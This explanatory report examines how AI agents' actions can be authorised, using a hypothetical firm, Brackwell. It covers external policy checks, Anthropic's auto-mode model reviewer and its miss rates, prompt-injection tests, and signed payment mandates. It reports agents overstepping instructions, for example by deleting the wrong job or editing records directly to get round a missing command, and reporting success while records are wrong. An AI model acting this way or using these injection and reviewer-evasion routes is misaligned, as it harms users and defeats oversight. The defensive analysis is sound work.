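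The trust condition may be stricter than it looks. By default, an agent starts with a score of 0.8, exactly the minimum needed to send money. Each refused request or other anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. A single refusal lowers a new agent's score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8. An honest mistake could stop Brackwell's payment agent from paying anyone for some time.

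An agent can pass its permission to another agent, but only in the same or a narrower form. If the original token allows *b* uses, expires at time *e* and can be passed on *d* more times, the new token's values must satisfy

*b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*

and the action and resource must stay the same. Because *d* falls at each step, the chain has to end. The gateway checks every link back to the original token, so Brackwell's payment agent could ask a helper to make one transfer without giving it general access to the account.

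Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two sets of simulated tasks in which text from outsiders contains malicious instructions. They measured how often the attacks succeeded and how often the agent still completed the user's task.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AGENTCAP | User's task completed under attack, without → with AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|
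| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

When nobody was attacking, the protection reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining attacks were meant only to change what the agent wrote, which a check on its actions cannot prevent. Others used details that the policy did not protect.

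These results probably overstate how well the system works. The researchers fixed their policies before the test and did not tailor them to particular attacks, but they had descriptions of the tasks users would request. Brackwell could not know all of its agents' future tasks so precisely. The researchers also ran each condition only once, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence.

AGENTCAP can also check a policy for contradictions before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because the rules required a permission that they prohibited agents from holding at the same time.

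### Rules that take history into account

An action that is harmless by itself can cause harm when it follows certain other actions. Suppose Brackwell's ordering agent reads a supplier's email, looks up the highest price Brackwell would pay for seals, and replies. Each step is part of its job. But if the email contained hidden instructions, the reply might reveal that price, much as opposing agents revealed their negotiating positions in the MIT Sloan-led study.

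Cedar is not designed to store earlier actions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies this as a limitation for agents whose permissions depend on the order of events. Other software would have to keep the history and supply the relevant parts to Cedar as facts.

FORGE, the system built by Palumbo and colleagues, keeps that history itself by recording messages, actions and results, and linking each one to whatever might have influenced it. Its rules can then forbid an external message that depends on both untrusted text and confidential data. The links carry through intermediate steps, so the rule still applies if the agent first summarises the price list in its notes, or if a second agent reads those notes and sends the email. As in Cedar, prohibitions override permissions.

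A history-based rule can also require steps to happen in a set order. In one demonstration, a coding agent could not publish its changes until security scans had passed, and scans it ran before making the changes did not count. Brackwell could similarly require that someone has confirmed a supplier's bank details since they last changed.

Palumbo and colleagues used τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service under detailed company rules, to test whether such controls interfere with ordinary work. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times, with and without FORGE. On average, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although Gemini's airline success rate fell slightly. The share of airline tasks that an agent completed on all four attempts rose from 58.0%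 to 67.3%.

Blocking forbidden actions can improve success because they often ruin the task. When FORGE refuses a cancellation, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can look for a permitted solution. Agents succeeded in 160 of the 199 attempts in which FORGE blocked an action.

The results were less favourable on AgentDojo, where attackers planted malicious instructions. FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9% compared with an agent that received repeated reminders of the user's request. But the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy, which banned all consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted text, reduced the completion rate to 33.2%. Brackwell's agents read suppliers' emails all day, so a rule like that would stop most of their work.

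Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. When the researchers replayed recorded requests, FORGE made about 24,000 decisions a second. At that rate it could check Brackwell's 3,000 monthly invoices in an eighth of a second, compared with 100 hours for a person. The replay didn't include updating the history, but live tests were fast too. With 32 agents running at once, the median delay was 0.19 milliseconds measured at the server and 0.72 milliseconds measured at the agent. Average task times on τ²-Bench rose by less than 7%.

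### Why the rules sit outside the agent

An external check evaluates the action an agent requests, regardless of how the agent came to request it. Putting the purchasing policy in the agent's prompt would be simpler, but according to AWS's guidance, this is insufficient because clever wording or prompt injection can manipulate an agent that relies on its prompt.

Palumbo and colleagues asked an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini to summarise a document containing hidden instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a prompt instruction not to leak information, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE's rules in place, it never sent them, and it still completed a legitimate email task every time.

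Agents also break rules when nobody is trying to trick them. In the τ²-Bench experiment, the company's rules were in the prompt throughout, yet FORGE blocked 246 actions. Agents tried to cancel tickets that were not eligible, add bags that customers had not requested, and send refunds to the wrong place. FORGE did not enforce the prompt's rule against using more than one tool at a time, and agents broke that rule in about 34% of the airline turns in which they used tools, with or without FORGE.

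These violations can be hard to notice afterwards. Reddy and colleagues studied τ²-Bench's airline tasks using tools that carried out any properly formatted request, even one the airline's policy prohibited. With GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures left the booking records wrong without producing an error message, so the agent could report that it had finished with no sign of a problem in the log.

The researchers then added four fixed checks that ran before any change to the records. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a repeat with three times as many attempts. With the more capable GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers did not repeat that test. An external check does not depend on the model following written instructions, which later models may do more reliably.

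Uchibeke, whose company develops authorisation software for agents, reports a more dramatic result from a public contest with a $5,000 prize. Attackers manipulated the model in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The comparison supports external enforcement, but it doesn't show how much legitimate work the restrictive policy would have blocked.

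A rule enforced outside the agent can still be a bad rule. Reddy and colleagues tested four checks with GPT-4o mini, and nearly all the improvement came from one, which tested whether a customer could cancel a booking. That check was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another was right only 5% of the time.

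## The case for approval by a second AI model

Suppose a Brackwell manager notices that someone has ordered the same seals twice and tells the ordering agent to cancel the duplicate. The agent finds two similar orders and cancels the wrong one, which the Leeds workshop had placed for its own repairs. A rule that lets the agent cancel orders under £500 would allow this. A rule against all cancellations would prevent the mistake but also block the cancellation the manager wanted.

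Whether the cancellation is harmful depends on what the manager meant. Supporters of model review propose that a second AI model read the manager's message alongside the proposed action and judge whether the message authorises the action.

The best-documented example comes from software work. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, lets the AI model Claude edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In its "auto mode", a model reviewer authorises many of these actions in the programmer's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else.

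A model can also recognise the same action in different forms. Anthropic's configuration guide warns that a rule requiring approval for commands beginning with "git push", which publishes code, misses a push written another way.

Model review is cheap enough to cover every request. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a reviewer that took a median of 3.3 seconds per decision and cost about $0.017 per programming task. At that price, a model could read Brackwell's 3,000 monthly invoices for about $51, while manual review at $6 per invoice would cost $18,000.

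### How auto mode reaches a decision

According to Anthropic's documentation, each action goes through these steps until one of them settles it.

1. *Fixed rules.* The user or employer can write rules that allow an action, refuse it or send it to a person.
2. *Automatic approval.* The software allows most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the folder where the agent is working.
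3. *Model review.* A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5 by default, judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands.

At its first step, auto mode suspends the user's broad approval rules and keeps the narrow ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed practically anything, so following them would have let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer.

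The reviewer has rules too, but they are written in ordinary English and a model interprets them. Some prohibitions are absolute, so the reviewer should never approve sending private code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks. The user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Other prohibitions do not apply if the action falls under a listed exception or the user explicitly requests it. For example, Claude may overwrite a project's shared history if the user asks for that specifically, but a general request to clean up the project is not enough.

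Even an absolute prohibition works only if the reviewer recognises the forbidden action. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, an earlier version of the reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

### What the reviewer sees

Anthropic deliberately withholds some information from the reviewer.

| Information | Shown to the reviewer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | They show what the user authorised |
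| The agent's commands and other actions, except simple lookups | Yes | They show what the agent is doing |
| The project's standing instructions | Yes | They apply to the agent and the reviewer alike |
| The agent's explanations | No | A persuasive excuse might win approval |
| Web pages, file contents and other tool results | No | They may contain prompt injections |

Trusted software adds a few facts, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work or whether code would go to a public destination. Separate software scans tool results for prompt injections and warns the agent about any it finds.

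Withholding tool results prevents the reviewer from checking where a detail came from. If the agent asks to delete a particular job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a reliable record or made it up. A reviewer with the same restrictions at Brackwell would see a payment to an account number, but not the invoice that supplied the number.

The March version worked in two stages. A fast check, instructed to err towards blocking, answered yes or no, and the model reasoned through the request only if that check objected. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

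In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwriting shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found made the reviewer worse overall.

### When the reviewer says no

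When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer approach. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the user goes back to approving actions manually. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action.

An agent working overnight may have nobody to ask. In the March design, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. Now the software refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. This avoids losing a night's work over a few mistaken blocks, but it also gives a misbehaving agent more chances.

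If the reviewer fails to return a verdict, the software refuses the action, which is safer than the Leeds policy's handling of missing data.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live company database.

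Harm at least that severe, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

These percentages do not give the rate of harm across all sessions, because Anthropic didn't report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would look slightly worse.

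The two groups may also have been doing different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each step himself when working on live systems. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. Longer auto mode sessions could bias the comparison in the other direction, because they give an agent more opportunities to cause harm.

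The comparison therefore can't show that switching to auto mode would reduce harm. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better suited to that question, and in it auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

### Tests by outside groups

Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, tried synthetic attacks on auto mode and shared some of them with Anthropic, which used them to improve the reviewer. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught.

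Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates but identifies questions that developers of such reviewers still have to settle, including when to intervene and what counts as a user's consent.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But without the reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so 720 attempts would have produced less than one success on average. Because the models already resist these attacks well on their own, the result is little evidence of how much the reviewer helps.

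The same test was more informative about Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool. Its reviewer, Auto-review, is a separate agent that approves or denies actions reaching outside a restricted area of the computer (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In the test, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. The restricted area may account for some of the difference, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

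A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence of protection against new ones. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later got an attack past auto mode in three of five runs.

### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested auto mode independently in April. Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests for infrastructure work, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The user's goal was clear, but many requests left the exact target or the risk unclear. Claude took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

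Part of the gap between this figure and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that never reached the reviewer. Ji and colleagues used simulated systems that kept their records in project files. When Claude could not find the expected command for a task, it often edited the records directly, and auto mode approves most edits to project files without review. Such edits accounted for 93 of the 253 actions. The equivalent at Brackwell would be an agent that cannot cancel an order in the purchasing system, so it deletes the order from a spreadsheet instead.

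The reviewer still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions among the 160 it did examine, and it wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. The remaining difference probably comes mostly from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Ji and colleagues wrote their requests to make it hard to tell which actions the user had authorised. They say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

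The reviewer tended to catch sweeping actions and miss narrowly targeted ones. It was suspicious of a command deleting several branches (separate lines of work on the same code) but rarely objected to deleting a single branch that belonged to a colleague. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this pattern, but such a weakness would be worrying at Brackwell, where a $7,790 payment to a fraudster looks much like any other payment.

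The test covered one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one run per request. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had introduced auto mode as a research preview, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. However, auto mode still allows most edits to project files without review.

### Showing the reviewer what would happen

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode again in October, using models from other companies as both the agent and the reviewer. Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the reviewer a short report of its effects. If the reviewer objects, Caper undoes the changes.

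The table shows the share of tasks that ended in harm. The tests without approval used different software from the other two, so comparisons with them are approximate.

| System | 682 tasks with various dangers | 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code with auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code with Caper instead | 10.0% | 6.9% |

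In one of the hidden-harm tasks, the user asked the agent to update a database with a standard command. Auto mode approved the command, which also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the reviewer blocked the command.

The reviewer model needed better information more than stricter instructions. Each hidden-harm task also had a harmless copy with the same request and command. The same reviewer wrongly blocked 61.8% of these copies when it saw only the conversation, and 1.0% when Caper also showed it the effects.

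Brackwell cannot make a bank transfer and then undo it if the reviewer objects. But it could calculate some consequences in advance, such as how many months of stock an order would leave, and show them to the reviewer.

### The main objections

One objection is that a model reviewer's errors are hard to predict. A bad rule fails in the same way every time, so Brackwell can find and correct it. A model's miss rate can be 17% on one set of cases and 70% on another, and nobody can list in advance which payments it will misjudge. Improving the reviewer can also create new errors. After Apollo's tests, for example, it missed some attacks that it had not missed before.

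The agent and reviewer may also share blind spots. In auto mode, one Claude model usually reviews another, and the two may misunderstand a request in the same way. Suppose Brackwell's payment agent makes 60 bad requests a month and the reviewer normally misses 10% of bad requests. If their errors are independent, six get through. If half of the bad requests come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, and it misses 90% of those and 10% of the rest, 30 get through.

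Hiding the agent's explanations stops it from talking the reviewer into a mistake, but does not remove assumptions that both models learned in training. A reviewer from another company might help, but would not be enough on its own. Wu and colleagues used an agent and a reviewer from different companies, and auto mode still missed most of the hidden harm because both models lacked the same information.

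A third objection is that a low probability of error is not a guarantee. If a reviewer misses 7% of harmful requests, and its decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* harmful attempts gets through is

1 − 0.93^*k*

If a reviewer misses 7% of the attempts it should block, and each miss is independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 20% for three attempts and 77% for twenty. Auto mode returns to manual approval at these two limits. Repeated attempts usually resemble one another, so a real reviewer would probably be more consistent than this assumes. But the calculation shows why a limit on blocked attempts matters even when the miss rate is low.

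The programmer Simon Willison makes a similar objection in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic itself says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends a fixed rule where users need a firm guarantee.

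### Combining rules with a model reviewer

The usual reply is that a company can use both fixed rules and a second model. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use fixed rules to refuse the most dangerous commands and leave auto mode to judge the rest. Gusto restricts agents' permissions before auto mode reviews a request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* similarly advises users to adjust the fixed boundary if too many routine actions need review, instead of teaching the reviewer to keep approving them.

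The guarantee this combination provides depends on which decisions the model can make. If it can only refuse requests that the rules already permit, even a very bad reviewer cannot authorise anything the rules forbid. In auto mode, the model can also approve actions that no rule covers, so a reviewer in Leeds could approve the £190 order from an unlisted supplier, which the workshop's policy refuses by default. The firm guarantee would then cover only actions that a fixed rule explicitly forbids.

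Companies also need to put their most important prohibitions in the fixed rules, because in auto mode an employee's personal exception can override the company's softer instructions to the reviewer, but not a fixed rule that blocks the action.

A model reviewer could reduce the work left for people. Suppose 15 of Brackwell's 3,000 monthly invoices are bad but satisfy every rule, and a reviewer performs as well as Anthropic's did in March, missing 17% of bad requests and wrongly blocking 0.4% of good ones. It would stop about 12 bad invoices and 12 good ones. A person could check those 24 in 48 minutes, compared with 100 hours for all 3,000. Brackwell would still pay about three bad invoices. Those error rates come from programming, so Brackwell would have to measure the rates on its own invoices first.

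## The case for refusing agents that cannot prove their authority

Brackwell's spending limits, three-way match and model reviewer all run inside Brackwell, where its bank cannot see them. The bank receives an instruction to send $7,790 to an account and has to decide whether the instruction is really Brackwell's. Similarly, the seal supplier might ship 2,000 seals and then hear that nobody at Brackwell wanted them.

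On this view, banks and sellers should refuse any agent that cannot prove its authority. This would work even for principals with no rules of their own, such as most consumers.

How much proof to demand depends on what the bank or seller could lose. Let *g* be its profit on a genuine instruction, *L* its loss on an unauthorised one, and *q* the chance that the instruction is unauthorised. Accepting pays on average when (1 − *q*)*g* > *qL*, or

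*q* < *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If a supplier makes $820 on an authorised $8,200 order and loses the $7,380 cost of the goods on an unauthorised one, it can accept orders without losing money overall as long as fewer than 10% are unauthorised. A bank that earns 30 cents on a $7,790 transfer, and must refund the whole sum if the transfer was unauthorised, can tolerate about one unauthorised transfer in 26,000. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a bank might be stricter than a supplier. If the law made the customer bear the loss, the bank's own loss, *L*, would be close to zero and it would have little financial reason to check.

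### What banks and shops did in October 2026

In September 2026, Meta released Muse, an AI assistant that can shop for its user. A month later, PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab had said within a week of each other that outside agents could not move customers' money. Madison Mills's *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reported that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking agents too.

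| Firm | Policy on outside agents | Origin of the report |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Keeps them out while it builds its own tools | The bank's results call |
| Citi | Bars them from logging in or making transactions | The bank's stated policy |
| Bank of America | Limits their access to deposits until it has rules on who is liable | CNBC interview, 14 October |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Remarks by its chief executive |
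| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them from its platforms | Unnamed sources, speaking to Axios |

The first three entries are based on *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), which draws partly on the Financial Times. Citi still lets customers give some outside services read-only access, so an agent might be able to see a balance but not spend it.

The reports contain little evidence of harm. Madison Mills's sources described agents that seemed to act without the user's instructions, but gave no figures for cases or losses. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said of the agents the broker blocked, "it's not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). PYMNTS put the number for Muse at dozens a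 week, still small for a broker of Schwab's size.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo (the investment firm, not Apollo Research) that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost them $47 billion a year. Their security concerns may still be valid, but a bank with this much at stake may be slow to accept even good proof of authority.

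Walmart chose to admit agents under conditions. On 21 October, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced "Agent Profiles", one for each agent inside the customer's account. The customer can approve every purchase or set a spending limit, and can switch the agent off at any time. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Walmart's examples of $50, $100 and $200 and notes that the company did not say whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. A per-order limit would not cap the agent's total spending.

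Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, including Muse, while promoting its own, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Of these companies, Walmart comes closest to refusing only agents that cannot prove their authority. Citi and Amazon customers cannot use an outside agent to make a transaction, even if they are willing to vouch for it.

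### An identity and a token

An agent that logs in with its user's password looks like the user. Madison Mills reports that many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity is user-directed, and Walmart describes order histories that mix the customer's purchases with the agent's. An agent therefore needs its own identity, linked to the person or company it acts for. The bank can then give the agent fewer rights than the customer, record its actions separately, and cut it off without locking the customer out.

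*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on this for NIST, the US standards agency. It suggests building on existing standards, including OAuth, which lets one service grant another limited access to an account. If Brackwell's bank accepted agents, OAuth could work like this.

1. The payment agent sends Brackwell's finance manager to the bank's own website.
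2. The manager signs in there, so the agent never sees the password.
3. The bank lists the permissions the agent wants, such as reading balances and paying invoices under $10,000, and the manager agrees.
4. The bank gives the agent a token, a piece of data that unlocks only those permissions and expires after a set time.
5. The agent presents the token with each request, and the manager can cancel it at any time.

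The list of permissions is called the token's scope. AGENTCAP's tokens also have a narrow scope, but Brackwell would issue those to its own agents, so they would prove nothing to the bank. Here the bank issues the token and knows what the manager agreed to.

A token like this usually covers a type of action. The bank can check that the agent may pay invoices under $10,000, but not whether Brackwell wants to pay this one. The token is also useless to a supplier that has never dealt with Brackwell and has no account for the manager to sign in to.

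### A signed mandate

A signed mandate can deal with both problems. For the order of seals, it might contain these terms.

```
Payer:     Brackwell Pumps
Agent:     Brackwell's ordering agent
Payee:     the seal supplier
Goods:     2,000 shaft seals
Maximum:   $8,200
Uses:      1
Expires:   18 December 2026, 17:00
```

The manager's device signs the mandate with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one. If the agent or a thief changes the amount from $8,200 to $82,000, the check fails.

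Write *P*, *A* and *T* for the mandate's payee, maximum amount and expiry time. A request to pay *a* to *p* at time *t* is within the mandate if the signature is valid and

*p* = *P*, *a* ≤ *A*, *t* ≤ *T*

The supplier must also confirm that nobody has already used the mandate and that the agent presenting it is the one it names. Otherwise, a thief could copy the mandate and use it.

The supplier also has to know whose key was used to sign the mandate. A valid signature shows only that the key's holder signed it, not that the holder works for Brackwell or may commit the company to spending $8,200. Some trusted record has to connect the key to a person and the person to a spending limit, and that record can be out of date.

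### A purchase while the user is away

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for exchanging such mandates. In the first version, published in September 2025, a purchase without the user present goes roughly as follows.

1. On Friday, a Brackwell manager asks the ordering agent to buy 2,000 seals if the price falls to $3.80 by Monday. The manager signs an "intent mandate" containing the request, its conditions and an expiry time.
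2. On Sunday, a supplier cuts its price to $3.75. The agent sends it the mandate.
3. The supplier signs a "cart" that fixes the goods and the total of $7,500. If it isn't sure that its seals are what the manager wants, it can insist that the manager come back and confirm.
4. The bank or card network receives a separate "payment mandate", which records that an agent made the purchase and that the user was absent. It can approve the payment, refuse it or ask for further confirmation.

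If the manager had been present, they would have signed the cart after seeing the exact seals and price. Because they were absent, their signature covers only the conditions, and the agent decides whether an offer meets them.

AP2 had no widely adopted implementation in early 2026, according to *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents in commerce by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They consider the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments companies Stripe and Tempo, the most mature of the protocols they compared. It suits small automatic purchases, such as data feeds. The agent requests the data, the seller's server replies with a demand for payment, the agent sends a payment credential, and the server returns a receipt.

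For repeated purchases, the agent can put money in escrow and sign a small voucher for each purchase. The deposit caps total spending unless someone tops it up. This arrangement gives the seller good evidence that it will be paid, but much less evidence that the agent's principal wanted the data.

### Using a virtual card instead

Brackwell could avoid most of this by giving the ordering agent a virtual card, a card number with no physical card. The issuer can set a spending limit, a list of permitted merchants and an expiry date. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* that the payments processor FIS has publicly recommended such cards for agents.

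| | Virtual card | Signed mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the limit | The card issuer | The seller, the bank or both |
| What the seller needs | Ordinary card payments | Software that can check mandates |
| What Brackwell can restrict | Merchant, amount and dates | Those, plus the goods and other conditions |
| What a thief could do with a copy | Spend up to the limit at permitted merchants | Nothing, if the seller checks the agent's identity |
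| Evidence of what Brackwell asked for | Very little | The signed terms |

For regular orders from a few known suppliers, the card provides much of the protection and needs far less new software. It is weaker when Brackwell and a supplier disagree about the goods. An agent with a $10,000 card could buy $8,200 of the wrong seals from a permitted supplier, and the card issuer would see nothing unusual.

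### What a valid signature leaves unproved

The mandate for 2,000 shaft seals has a similar gap. Brackwell's pumps might need 25 mm seals, and the agent might order 28 mm ones for $8,000. The signature would be valid, the price would be under the maximum, and the supplier would have done nothing wrong, but Brackwell would have 2,000 seals it couldn't use.

Adding the diameter to the mandate would prevent this mistake, but a mandate, like an encoded rule, covers only the details its author thought to include.

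A manipulated agent can also stay within its mandate. Prompt injection on a product page might make it choose the most expensive seals under the limit. The manager signed the mandate before the agent read that page, so every signature check still passes. Drawing on 142 papers, protocol documents and other sources, Mao and colleagues identify 12 routes by which failures like this spread from an agent's reasoning and tools to the payment itself. They say current payment protocols leave gaps in authorisation. They also warn that some routes are more speculative than others, so the survey is better at showing where attacks could happen than how often they do.

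The agent might even write the mandate that the manager signs. If the manager asks for "more of the usual seals" and the agent turns this into formal terms, the signature is only as reliable as the manager's reading of those terms. A manager who signs 40 mandates a day may read them no more carefully than 40 approval requests.

Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol adds a check after delivery. The buyer's money goes into escrow, and a separate "evaluator" agent judges whether the goods meet the agreed terms before the seller gets paid. This could catch a supplier that sent 1,900 seals, but it would not help with the 28 mm seals, because the agent had agreed to buy that size. Mao and colleagues add that the evaluator is a new target for attack.

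### Who pays when the parties disagree

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has asked how users can give agents secure consent, especially for multiple transactions, and who should be liable for mistaken or fraudulent ones. *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains why existing UK rules do not settle this. Payment companies generally bear the loss from unauthorised transactions, but a user who gives an agent £100 a month has not specifically authorised any single purchase.

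The firm expects that regulators may first ask whether the user authorised the agent at all, and then whether each payment stayed within the limits the user set.

| What happened | Did the user authorise the agent? | Was the payment within the limits? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief sets up an agent with stolen account details | No | Does not arise |
| The user's agent spends £130 in a month | Yes | Not all of it |
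| The user's agent spends £90 on the wrong printer ink | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, the payment company would generally bear the loss, as it does now. In the second, Pinsent Masons suggests that whoever deployed the agent might bear some responsibility. The third passes both tests, so the user would need another remedy, such as a right to return the ink. The firm suggests cooling-off periods and a right to contest purchases made by agents.

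US customers who share their passwords with AI agents may be in a worse position. According to Dunya News, a person in the banking industry told reporters that the resulting transactions cannot count as unauthorised. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) reports the bank's warning that customers could be responsible for what an agent does with access they gave it, subject to consumer protection law. Regulators are reportedly examining whether banks' policies on this are unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

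Cross writes that card-network rules assume a human buyer and, by default, leave the seller to bear the loss on disputed agent purchases. A seller with a signed mandate could at least show that it supplied what the terms allowed. That would help an honest supplier but make it harder for Brackwell to recover money lost through a badly worded mandate. Mandates may therefore move some losses from sellers and banks to the people who sign them.

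### Refusal without a common standard

Refusing agents that cannot prove their authority is reasonable only if honest agents have a practical way to get that proof. Otherwise, their users may go back to sharing passwords. Banks already struggle to distinguish an agent from a person, so a strict policy could stop the agents that identify themselves and miss the ones that don't. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's browser agent made purchases covertly.

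Each bank and shop could also demand a different kind of proof. Brackwell's agent might need a profile at one supplier, an AP2 mandate for another and a token from its bank. Breeden warned about this fragmentation, and about "walled gardens" in which an agent works only with certain companies. A large shop that sells its own agent has an obvious reason to build a walled garden.

NIST's project could help establish common methods. Booth and colleagues asked for comments by 2 April 2026 on questions that include how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to link its actions to a human's authorisation. They plan to publish a practical guide with worked examples. But the first phase covers agents inside an organisation that controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, and a supplier receiving its first order from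 Brackwell's ordering agent would be dealing with one of these.

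## Whether people catch harmful actions among many requests

Every approach described so far leaves some requests to a person. Brackwell's rules escalate the cases they don't settle, auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, and a supplier can require a manager to confirm an order. How much human review protects Brackwell depends on how many requests arrive and how often the person notices a harmful one.

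Suppose Brackwell's agents make 10,000 requests a day. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take 333 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 48 people on seven-hour shifts. If rules settle most requests and escalate 2%, one person can review the remaining 200 in under seven hours.

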